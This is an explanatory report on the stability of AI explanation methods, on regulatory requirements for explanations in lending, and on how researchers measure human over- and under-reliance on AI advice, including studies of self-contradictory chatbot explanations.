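The smoothed scores are the exact slopes of a different function, the average of max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) over the noisy copies. At (0.51, 0.50) that function equals about 0.56, while the model's output is 0.51. They also give *x*<sub>2</sub> almost half the influence, although the model's slope for *x*<sub>2</sub> is zero there.

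The smoothed scores predict the effects of larger changes better. The table compares each gradient's prediction with the actual result when one input moves by 0.1 from (0.51, 0.50).

| Change | Actual effect on the output | Plain gradient's prediction | Averaged gradient's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise *x*<sub>1</sub> by 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Lower *x*<sub>1</sub> by 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
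| Raise *x*<sub>2</sub> by 0.1 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Lower *x*<sub>2</sub> by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

The plain gradient is exactly right twice and off by 0.09 twice. The averaged gradient is off by between 0.04 and 0.05 every time, so its total squared error is about half that of the plain gradient. For changes of 0.005, the plain gradient makes no errors. This may help explain why Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing could improve both faithfulness and stability, while SmoothGrad ranks poorly in other tests. The amount of noise determines the size of change the explanation describes, so anyone who publishes smoothed explanations should state how much noise they used.

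### Changing the model

A developer can also smooth the model without changing the explanation method. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, by Xue, Alur and Wong, starts with a photograph of a goldfish. When given only the quarter of the picture that SHAP ranked as most important, an image classifier still assigned "goldfish" a probability of 96%. Adding one more small patch of the same photograph changed the classifier's answer to "axolotl".

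Their remedy, Multiplicative Smoothing, blanks out parts of the input at random and averages the model's outputs:

$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}_s\left[h(x\odot s)\right]$$

Here *h* is the original model, and *s* is a mask that keeps each feature with probability *λ* and sets it to zero otherwise. No single feature can now have much effect on the average. If the two likeliest classes have probabilities *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* when the smoothed model sees only the features in the explanation, the answer is certain to survive the addition of up to

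$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

further features. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a *λ* of 1/4, this comes to 1.2, which guarantees one extra feature. With a *λ* of 1/8 and the same probabilities, it guarantees two, but the model then sees only an eighth of its input at a time. Xue and colleagues found that accuracy fell as *λ* decreased, most sharply for an older image network called ResNet50. A more recent image model and a language model coped better. In most of their experiments each prediction took 64 runs of the original model.

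Xue and colleagues call this property stability, but it concerns a single case. If the bank explained Nadia's refusal by her balance and income, the guarantee would mean that adding one more entry from her file to that explanation could not reverse the refusal. Tom could still get a different explanation. On the max function with a *λ* of 1/2, the smoothed output at (0.51, 0.50) drops from 0.51 to 0.38, and the gradient still jumps from (0.50, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.50) between the two points. The bank would also have to use the smoothed model to make its decisions, because the guarantee does not apply to the original one.

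Khan and colleagues do address similar inputs. They define an explanation method's "astuteness" as the probability that two nearby cases get suitably close explanations:

$$A_{r,c}=\Pr\Big[\|e(x)-e(x')\|\le c\,\|x-x'\|\ \Big|\ \|x-x'\|\le r\Big]$$

As with the older measures, a tool that gives everyone the same explanation gets a perfect score. A version of Lin and colleagues' limit on SHAP that allows for exceptions is more useful. It only requires the model's output to change gradually between most nearby cases. If there are 20 features and the output usually changes at most half as fast as the inputs, most pairs of applicants who are 0.01 apart should get explanations within about 0.045 of each other. The share of exceptions may be higher for explanations than for predictions, because SHAP also runs the model on partly blank files, where its output may change more abruptly.

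A developer can therefore get steadier SHAP explanations by training a model whose output changes more gradually. On simulated data, Khan and colleagues retrained a neural network with a penalty on steepness, and the explanations of neighbouring points became more alike. Their theorems do not cover plain gradients, which are stable only if the function also has no sharp corners. Smoothness also has a drawback, because some decisions should change abruptly. If a bank may not lend to anyone under 18, its model has to treat applicants just under 18 differently from those who have just turned 18.

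Another option is to withhold explanations that are likely to be unstable. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) found that SHAP explanations were more stable for cases with low aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and which more data would not reduce. The researchers also tried rejecting explanations for the 30% of cases with the most epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the model has seen too few similar examples. A lender that owes every refused applicant a reason can't withhold explanations, but it could pass those cases to a person.

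### Is accuracy enough?

Elangovan and Ting argue that unstable explanations are a problem in medical imaging even if a model's predictions are accurate. They say that regulatory guidance, position papers and surveys of clinicians all treat trustworthy explanations as a condition for using AI in medicine. They also argue that clinicians lose trust when explanations change, even when the diagnoses are right, and that a hospital choosing between equally accurate models should prefer the one with more stable explanations.

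The advice about equally accurate models is reasonable if the steadier explanations are also faithful, since following it doesn't reduce accuracy. The argument from trust is weaker. A clinician may be right to lose confidence in an erratic explanation, and she would stay confident in a stable one even if it were false.

A better reply is that accuracy tests can miss a serious defect in the model. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this by constructing two models that differ only in the weight they give to a feature that is always zero in the test data. In a bank, the feature might be a kind of debt that no applicant has yet had. The two models produce identical outputs on every test file, so no test of those outputs can tell them apart. Once applicants with that debt appear, one of the models may go badly wrong.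 In the researchers' simulation, its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41. Checking the model's gradients would have revealed the extra weight in advance.

SHAP would not have revealed it. If the box is empty in every file, SHAP replaces one empty box with another, so the output does not change and the box gets a score of zero. The proof therefore supports inspecting the model's internals, but many common explanation tools would not help. The proof also shows only that such pairs of models exist, not how common they are.

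Shakhovska and colleagues propose testing a system's predictions and explanations separately, and relying on the system only if it passes both tests. They tried this on 30,066 messages from Telegram channels that report on war, using a model that predicted which messages people would forward most. They judged its predictions by coverage, the share of cases in which a set of likely answers included the right one, aiming for 0.90. With 2,400 training messages, coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 by May as the news changed. Training on 300 messages instead of 4,000 hardly affected coverage, but the distance between the model's overall attributions and a reference profile rose from 0.13 to 0.33.

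These results show that the two tests can fail at different times. But the explanation test measured how far a model's general pattern of attributions had moved from a reference, which is closer to consistency across versions than to stability between similar cases. A large distance also doesn't mean the explanations are unfaithful, since a model trained on 300 messages may really rely on different words. To test stability between similar inputs, the researchers suggest sampling neighbours, measuring how fast the explanation changes and calculating a statistical upper limit on that rate. This limit describes typical neighbours and can't rule out a rare bad one. The researchers also note that these tests require access to the model's internals, so a bank that buys its predictions from a vendor would need the vendor or an outside auditor to run them.

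### Stable advice can be useless

Sometimes an explanation cannot be made stable without defeating its purpose. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) imagine a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Van Erven had struggled to get a new Dutch railway card because the system kept rejecting his photograph, and he could not work out why.

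Let *x* be the person's brightness minus the background's, and suppose the website accepts pictures with an *x* of −1 or below, or 1 or above. Users can change *x* by at most 1. Someone at −0.5 can reach −1 but not 1, so a useful score must be negative, meaning "lower *x*". Someone at 0.5 can reach only 1, so the score must be positive. A continuous score must pass through zero to go from negative to positive, so a user somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5 gets a score of zero. That score doesn't show which way to change *x*, even though an acceptable picture is within reach. The table shows what different methods give if the model's output is *x*² and the website accepts outputs of 1 or more.

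| Method | Score at −0.5 | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient or SmoothGrad | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Change to the nearest accepted picture | −0.5 | −1 or 1 | 0.5 |

Gradients give useful advice everywhere except at *x* = 0. Integrated Gradients points the user at *x* = −0.5 in the wrong direction. A counterfactual explanation, which gives the nearest accepted picture, is always useful, but its advice jumps from −0.99 at *x* = −0.01 to 0.99 at *x* = 0.01. When Fokkema and colleagues tested attribution methods on a rejected picture, every method gave all the pixels the same score, which didn't show the user which part to lighten or darken.

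Their theorem generalises this to users who can change their input only up to some distance and who care only about the model's output before and after the change. It assumes that these users would be dissatisfied with some outputs and accept others, and that the space of possible inputs contains at least one line longer than the largest change they can make. Under these conditions, there is always some continuous model for which no attribution method can both change continuously and always point towards a useful change. Continuity sets no limit on how fast the explanation may change, so a stricter stability rule would be at least as hard to satisfy.

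The theorem does not apply to every model. Fokkema and colleagues prove that continuous, useful advice is possible when the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that any blend of two accepted inputs is also accepted. Linear models meet this condition. But a bank can't assume its model is exempt from the theorem merely because more money always helps an applicant.

Suppose a bank approves anyone for whom max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) is at least 0.6, and an applicant at (0.51, 0.50) can move a straight-line distance of 0.1. She would be approved if she raised *x*<sub>1</sub> alone by 0.09, as the plain gradient suggests. If she followed the averaged gradient of (0.53, 0.47), she would split the move between both inputs, reach about (0.585, 0.567) and still be rejected. The averaged gradient is stable because it blends two options, either of which would have worked alone.

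These results count against requiring stable advice more than against requiring stable attributions in general. A letter that ranks the factors behind a decision does not necessarily recommend which way to change them, and Fokkema and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a stable ranking. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest ways around the problem. The website could list every useful change, telling the user at 0 that either a much darker or a much lighter background would work, though an option would still drop off the list once it was out of reach. It could also describe a more abstract feature and advise everyone to increase the contrast.

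A third possibility is to accept that similar people will sometimes get very different advice. Exact ties between two options are rare, but near-identical users close to a tie may get opposite advice. If an organisation has to choose, Fokkema and colleagues would put useful advice ahead of stability. That seems right for Nadia, who loses little if Tom gets different advice but could waste two years on advice that doesn't work.

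### What the rules require

The relevant articles of the EU's AI Act do not require explanations to be consistent, although some researchers cite the Act as if it did. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, resist the tendency to over-rely on it and override it when necessary. Article 86 requires explanations to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The researchers' claim may come from Article 15, which requires systems to "perform consistently", but that phrase refers to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

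One could still derive a requirement for repeatability from these articles. If two SHAP runs on Alice's file share none of their top three factors, they can hardly both describe the main elements of one decision. A requirement for stability would be harder to derive, because Article 86 entitles Nadia to an explanation of her own refusal but not to the same explanation as Tom.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave lenders more time to comply with some of these rules. The National Law Review reports that the deadline for high-risk uses such as credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new deadline applies to Articles 13 and 14 of the original Act. For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a deadline of August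 2028.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev that predates the amendment, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right to explanation starts. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, keeps that as the general date and does not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so on a plain reading the right already applies. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply to credit assessment until December 2027. A bank might argue that it owes no explanation under the article until then.

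US lending law comes closer to requiring faithfulness. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to be specific, and the official commentary requires them to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Neither requires lenders to compare one applicant's reasons with another's.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four voluntary principles for explainable AI in 2021. Systems should provide explanations, users should be able to understand them, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. None of the four requires similar cases to get similar explanations. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework by researchers whom Elangovan and Ting describe as affiliated with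 the US Food and Drug Administration, does include consistency, alongside plausibility, fidelity and usefulness to clinicians, but it is a non-binding research proposal.

If regulators wanted a rule, they could require a lender to name its explanation method and settings, rerun the method with several random seeds and report only the reasons that appear every time. When two similar applicants got different reasons, the lender would have to show that the model had treated them differently. For Nadia and Tom, it could swap their balances and check whether the model's reason for refusing each of them changed as their letters implied it would. This rule would detect erratic software without forcing the lender to give Nadia and Tom the same false reason.

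## How is appropriate reliance measured?

Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system are expected to avoid over-relying on it. To test whether someone over-relies, researchers need to know what the system advised, what the correct answer was and how the person would have decided alone. In most experiments, they learn how the person would have decided by asking for an answer before showing the advice.

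### Answering before and after the advice

In the standard experiment, a participant studies a case and answers, then sees the AI's advice and answers again. Researchers compare both answers with the correct one. The design comes from research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system because the "judge" decides and the "advisor" only recommends.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this design with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. They earned 12 cents for every correct decision. One group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its advice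 was wrong. This gave them enough bad advice to study, but participants' accuracy in the experiment is a poor guide to how they would do with the AI's usual mix of good and bad advice.

In the simpler one-step design, participants see the case and the advice together and give one answer. This takes less time and is probably closer to how a loan officer works. Researchers can measure how often people's answers match the advice and, if a second group answers without advice, how much the advice changes accuracy on average. But when a participant agrees with the AI, they can't tell whether she followed it or would have given the same answer anyway. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-step design and four used the one-step design, with some using both.

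Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A participant who has committed to an answer has already thought about the case and may be reluctant to back down. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that people who see an explanation before forming their own view can become anchored to it. Two-step experiments may therefore underestimate reliance in an office where the advice appears on the screen with the file. Participants may also notice their own mistakes on a second look, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the corrections to the AI. They could estimate how often this happens by giving another group a second look without advice.

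### One hundred decisions

Suppose a loan officer decides twice whether to approve or refuse each of 100 files. She keeps her first answer whenever the model agrees with it.

| Her first answer | The model's advice | Files | What she does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 28, stays in 12 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Switches in 6, stays in 4 | 4 |
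| Right | Right | 45 | Keeps her answer | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

The advice raises her accuracy from 55% to 77%, but the model alone is right 85% of the time, so the bank would have made fewer mistakes by following the model on every file.

The simplest measures count how often she follows the advice or fails to.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of final answers that match the advice | 84 of 100, or 84% |
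| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which she adopts the advice | 34 of 50, or 68% |
| Over-reliance rate | Share of wrong advice that her final answer matches | 11 of 15, or 73% |
| Under-reliance rate | Share of right advice that her final answer goes against | 12 of 85, or 14% |

Agreement overstates her reliance on the model, because she had already reached 50 of the 84 matching answers by herself. The switch fraction leaves those 50 out but counts good and bad switches alike. When the answers are numbers, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first answer. If she first puts an applicant's risk of default at 20%, the model predicts 40% and she settles on 35%, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75.

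Over-reliance rates are hard to compare because researchers count different cases and divide by different totals. The rate in the table, 73%, includes the five files on which the officer and the model made the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis count only right answers that she changed to wrong ones, and divide by all initial disagreements, which gives 6 out of 50, or 12%.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only the disagreements. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of her wrong first answers that she corrects after right advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of her right first answers that she keeps despite wrong advice:

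$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}=\frac{28}{40}=0.70$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}=\frac{4}{10}=0.40$$

RAIR and RSR must be read together to show how well she tells good advice from bad. Someone who always follows the model has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who always ignores it has the reverse. She switches 70% of the time when the model is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so she is only slightly more likely to accept good advice than bad. If she had switched at random in 68% of the disagreements, her accuracy would have averaged 75.4%, which is 1.6 percentage points below the 77% she achieved.

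Explanations can move the two measures in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that scored features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. A single combined score can hide such a change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants who saw explanations overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, against 40.0% for those who didn't. The difference in overrides could easily be due to chance, but the researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. The loan officer's combined score would rise from 77% to 85% if she accepted all the advice without judging it.

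RAIR and RSR can also be based on very few decisions. In the hotel experiment, the AI was right on eight reviews and wrong on eight, and participants judged a little over half of the reviews correctly on their own. If they did about equally well on both sets, RAIR and RSR were each based on roughly four decisions per person. That may be enough to compare groups of a hundred people, but not to assess an individual.

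How high the two measures need to be depends on the task. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with the AI does better than either would alone, which other researchers call complementary performance. The officer's final accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$45+40\times\text{RAIR}+10\times\text{RSR}$$

To beat the model's 85% with an RSR of 0.40, she would need an RAIR above 0.90. With her current RAIR of 0.70, she would get only 83% even if she rejected all the wrong advice.

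### Questionnaires about trust

Asking people how far they trust the AI is much easier than measuring their reliance, but it may miss changes in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues also asked participants to rate four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", from 1 to 7. Average trust was similar without highlights (4.45) and with them (4.40), but RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

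In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the connection was not close. The correlation was 0.425, so their reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

A questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people follow advice would still not measure appropriate reliance, because it would give the same score to people who follow advice equally often but differ in how many decisions they get right. Suppose two officers each decide 100 cases, disagree with the model on 50, and switch to its answer in 34 of those. One switches only when the model is right and gets 89 of the 100 decisions right. The other accepts all ten pieces of wrong advice and 24 pieces of right advice, and gets 69 right.

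### Following too rarely or following the wrong advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. They treat each decision as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation, and compare the person's actual score with the score an ideal decision-maker could achieve.

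| Score | Definition | The officer's 100 files |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, *R*<sub>0</sub> | The better of the person alone and the AI alone | 85% |
| Benchmark, *R* | An ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information to choose between the two answers | At most 95% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, *R<sup>m</sup>* | The same ideal decision-maker, but forced to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person | 89% |
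| Actual performance, *B* | The person with the AI's advice | 77% |

If the ideal officer can always tell which answer is right, the benchmark is 95%, because she errs only on the five files where both answers are wrong. She follows the model in 40 of the 50 disagreements, or 80%. The real officer follows it in 34, or 68%, so by this definition she under-relies on it. If the ideal officer could also follow the model in only 34 disagreements, she would choose 34 of the 40 in which it was right, get the other six wrong, and score 89%.

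The real officer is 18 points below the benchmark. She loses six because she follows the model too rarely and 12 because she follows it on the wrong files. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the two sets of answers could add to the baseline:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_0}=\frac{95-89}{95-85}=0.6$$

$$\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_0}=\frac{89-77}{95-85}=1.2$$

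The losses add up to 1.8. Any total above 1 means that the person did worse than the baseline.

The officer needs to follow the model more often overall and get better at spotting its mistakes. A manager who saw her over-reliance rate of 73% might instead tell her to be more sceptical of the model. If she became more sceptical across the board, she would reject more good advice than bad, and her accuracy would probably fall. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition leads to this kind of confusion because it doesn't separate a person's general willingness to follow the AI from their ability to judge a particular case.

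The split between 6 and 12 points, however, depends on the generous assumption that something in the files, or in the officer's knowledge of borrowers, would let an ideal officer recognise all ten cases in which the real officer was right and the model wrong. If those cases looked just like the others, the ideal officer would follow the model every time and score 85%. If she had to follow it in only 68% of disagreements, she would have to choose them at random and would average 75.4%. The real officer did slightly better than that, so her whole shortfall of eight points would come from following the model too rarely.

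Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the benchmark by treating every case as fully predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding whether the person or the AI did better in each group. The true value is probably between the two. A bank that used the framework should report both limits, since the remedy depends on the result. Telling the officer how accurate the model is might be enough if she follows it too rarely, but she would need information about particular files to recognise its mistakes.

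Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI could do better together. In another, participants answered questions from a US law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed it too often, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

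The third experiment compared the two designs by showing some participants the AI's advice only after they had predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested, and showing others the advice from the start. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first lost less from following the AI too often or too rarely, but slightly more from poorly distinguishing between cases. The design can therefore affect reliance even when accuracy looks the same.

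The framework assumes that the final answer will be either the person's first answer or the AI's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often settle on a value in between. It also doesn't show whether poor discrimination comes from misjudging the AI or from misjudging oneself.

### Competing definitions

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which underlies RAIR and RSR. The other two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the AI changed the person's mind and whether the result was good or bad. The table applies the review's labels to the officer's 100 files.

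| What happened | Files | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| She was wrong and switched to right advice | 28 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| She was wrong and rejected right advice | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
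| She was right and switched to wrong advice | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| She was right and rejected wrong advice | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Both wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Under the traditional view, the officer over-relied on the AI 11 times. Under the appropriateness view, which calls over-reliance "incorrect AI reliance", she did so 6 times. The count rises to 34 under the dominance view, which includes every case in which she changed her answer to match the AI's, even the 28 in which the change corrected a mistake.

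A bank that wants to know how many bad decisions get past its officers should count the five shared mistakes. But those mistakes don't show whether the officer gave in to the model, since she would have made them without it. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference also matters ethically, because persuading someone to abandon a right answer is worse than failing to correct a wrong one.

All three views are outcome-graded, and Fok and Weld object that such grading can give opposite verdicts on identical cases. Suppose two loan applications contain the same information, the AI recommends approving both, and the loan officer does so. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the officer relied appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, although she had no way to tell them apart. Strategy-graded reliance avoids this problem because it depends on what she could have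 expected beforehand, and Guo and colleagues' framework quantifies it.

Good reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know when the AI is right, and they answer for themselves when it is wrong. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and 82% with the AI, while Blake goes from 50% to 55%. Yet both rely on the AI almost perfectly by the traditional definition, which gives Blake credit for rejecting a wrong answer even if his own is also wrong. This can't happen when the only choices are to approve or refuse, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one.

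### Advice in the form of a long text

These measures work poorly when the advice is a page of prose. Suppose a chatbot writes a memo recommending that the bank refuse Nadia a loan because her savings are low, her income is unstable and she once missed a payment. The loan officer agrees about the savings, deletes the missed payment because it belongs to another customer, and approves the loan. She rejected the recommendation but kept most of the reasoning, so neither "followed" nor "did not follow" describes her response well.

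*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much of an AI's text people keep. One option is edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Other methods compare meaning sentence by sentence, or record which parts of an answer a person accepts. Edit distance is easy to calculate but can mislead, since changing "refuse" to "approve" alters only one word but reverses a memo's recommendation.

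Recording which parts the officer keeps seems more useful, provided someone also checks whether each part is right. If a memo makes ten factual claims, eight of them true, and she keeps those eight and one false one, she has accepted all the correct advice and half of the incorrect advice. But the claims may not matter equally. Researchers also can't calculate RAIR or RSR unless she first writes down her own view of each point, and a chatbot may raise points she would never have considered.

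Reliance is also harder to measure in conversations, because a chatbot can influence someone long before it recommends anything. If its first reply describes Nadia's file as a question of savings, the officer may spend the rest of the conversation asking about savings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how people adopt a chatbot's ideas from one turn to the next, including whether early suggestions anchor later decisions.

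When a task has no correct answer, such as career advice, one proposal is to judge reliance by its results. A person over-relies if she relies on the model and fails to reach her goal. She under-relies if she fails without the model but would have succeeded by relying on it. These definitions cover more uses, but they bring back the problem of luck, since a sensible plan can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. Researchers may also have to wait weeks to see the results of ordinary advice, and perhaps years to see the outcome of a loan.

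Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether people check what they read, such as by opening the sources, and running controlled studies with planted errors. A bank could put a false income figure in some of the chatbot's memos and see whether officers correct it before deciding. The correct figure would provide a clear right answer even within a long text. The result would depend on how easy the errors were to spot, so the bank should base them on mistakes the chatbot actually makes.

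## Do people notice inconsistent explanations, and do they rely less on them?

People follow a chatbot's answer less often when its explanation contradicts itself, but in the largest experiment on this, their caution did not make them more accurate. Researchers know much less about what people do when two similar cases get different explanations. The relevant experiments varied different things: whether one answer contradicted itself, whether several answers to the same question agreed, whether explanations changed after a model update, and whether they changed when a case changed slightly.

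### Contradictions within one answer

After watching people use ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues ran an online experiment with 308 US adults. Participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious chatbot called Theta supplied an answer to each question, half of them wrong. The researchers took the questions from children's trivia books and kept only those that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so that participants would seldom know the answer already.

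To write Theta's explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't. They hadn't planned any contradictions but found them in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. In another, it wrote that skin contains more water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In the third, it wrote that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't bear live young, then mentioned echidnas, which don't either.

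Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the wrong one was right, and accuracy was therefore 30.3% and 16.7% respectively.

Contradictions made people less likely to follow a wrong answer, but in about seven in ten responses they still followed one that came with evidence against it. They were about as likely to accept a wrong answer with a contradictory explanation as one with no explanation (about 73%). The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation without making people especially sceptical of the answer.

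The comparison is based on only three questions, and people may have had other reasons to doubt those answers. A participant with a rough idea of Brazil's size might have rejected the first answer regardless of the explanation. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment couldn't show whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to accept a right answer.

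Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) filled that gap in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They recruited 604 US adults who had no background in computing and used chatbots no more than once or twice a week. For each of 12 trivia questions, they prepared four responses from Theta: right and consistent, right and contradictory, wrong and consistent, and wrong and contradictory. Each participant saw eight responses, two of each kind. In one right but contradictory response, Theta answered that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, added that the government had completely banned diving there, and then described the licensed companies that take divers there.

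| | Consistent responses | Contradictory responses |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with Theta | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Participant answered correctly | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Participant wanted to ask a follow-up question | 22.0% | 43.4% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 7) | 5.24 | 4.68 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 4.20 |
| Time spent on the question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

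People clearly noticed the contradictions. They took longer, had more questions and followed Theta less, but they were no more or less accurate. Since half of Theta's answers were right, this implies that agreement fell about as much for right answers as for wrong ones.

One reason may be that participants had no way to act on their doubts. They could write down a follow-up question, but Theta never replied, and its responses included no sources. In the earlier sessions with ChatGPT, the participant who noticed two different dates for Tesla's first car kept asking until ChatGPT gave the right answer. Noticing a contradiction may be more useful to people when they can look into it.

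The design was also artificial because half of all responses contained a contradiction, probably far more than people see in practice. This may have made participants more wary. At least one of the official answers is also debatable. Theta was scored as correct when it said that our eyes have more than a million moving parts. Its explanation reached that figure by counting light-sensitive cells, but acknowledged that these may not really be moving parts. The researchers would have marked a participant wrong for reasonably rejecting that answer.

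The experiment mainly tested whether the way people hear about language models affects how they use them. Before the questions, three-quarters of the participants watched a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Overall agreement with Theta was between 74% and 77% in every group, including people who saw no video. But those who watched the "machines" video agreed with consistent responses 87.3% of the time and with contradictory ones only 57.1% of the time. The video seems to have made them more sensitive to contradictions without making them more suspicious in general. This sensitivity would help them only if contradictory answers were usually wrong.

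### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues also varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants agreed with the answer. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, show how accurate people would be if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time and they kept responding the same way.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Accuracy if Theta is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if Theta is right 90% of the time |
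|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what calibrated reliance requires. But the best choice depends on how good the chatbot is. Sources alone give the highest accuracy when Theta is right half the time, while sources with an explanation do better once it is right more than about 57% of the time, because people then gain more from accepting good answers than they lose from accepting bad ones. (People agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones when they saw nothing else, because the researchers had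 chosen questions on which intuition tends to mislead.)

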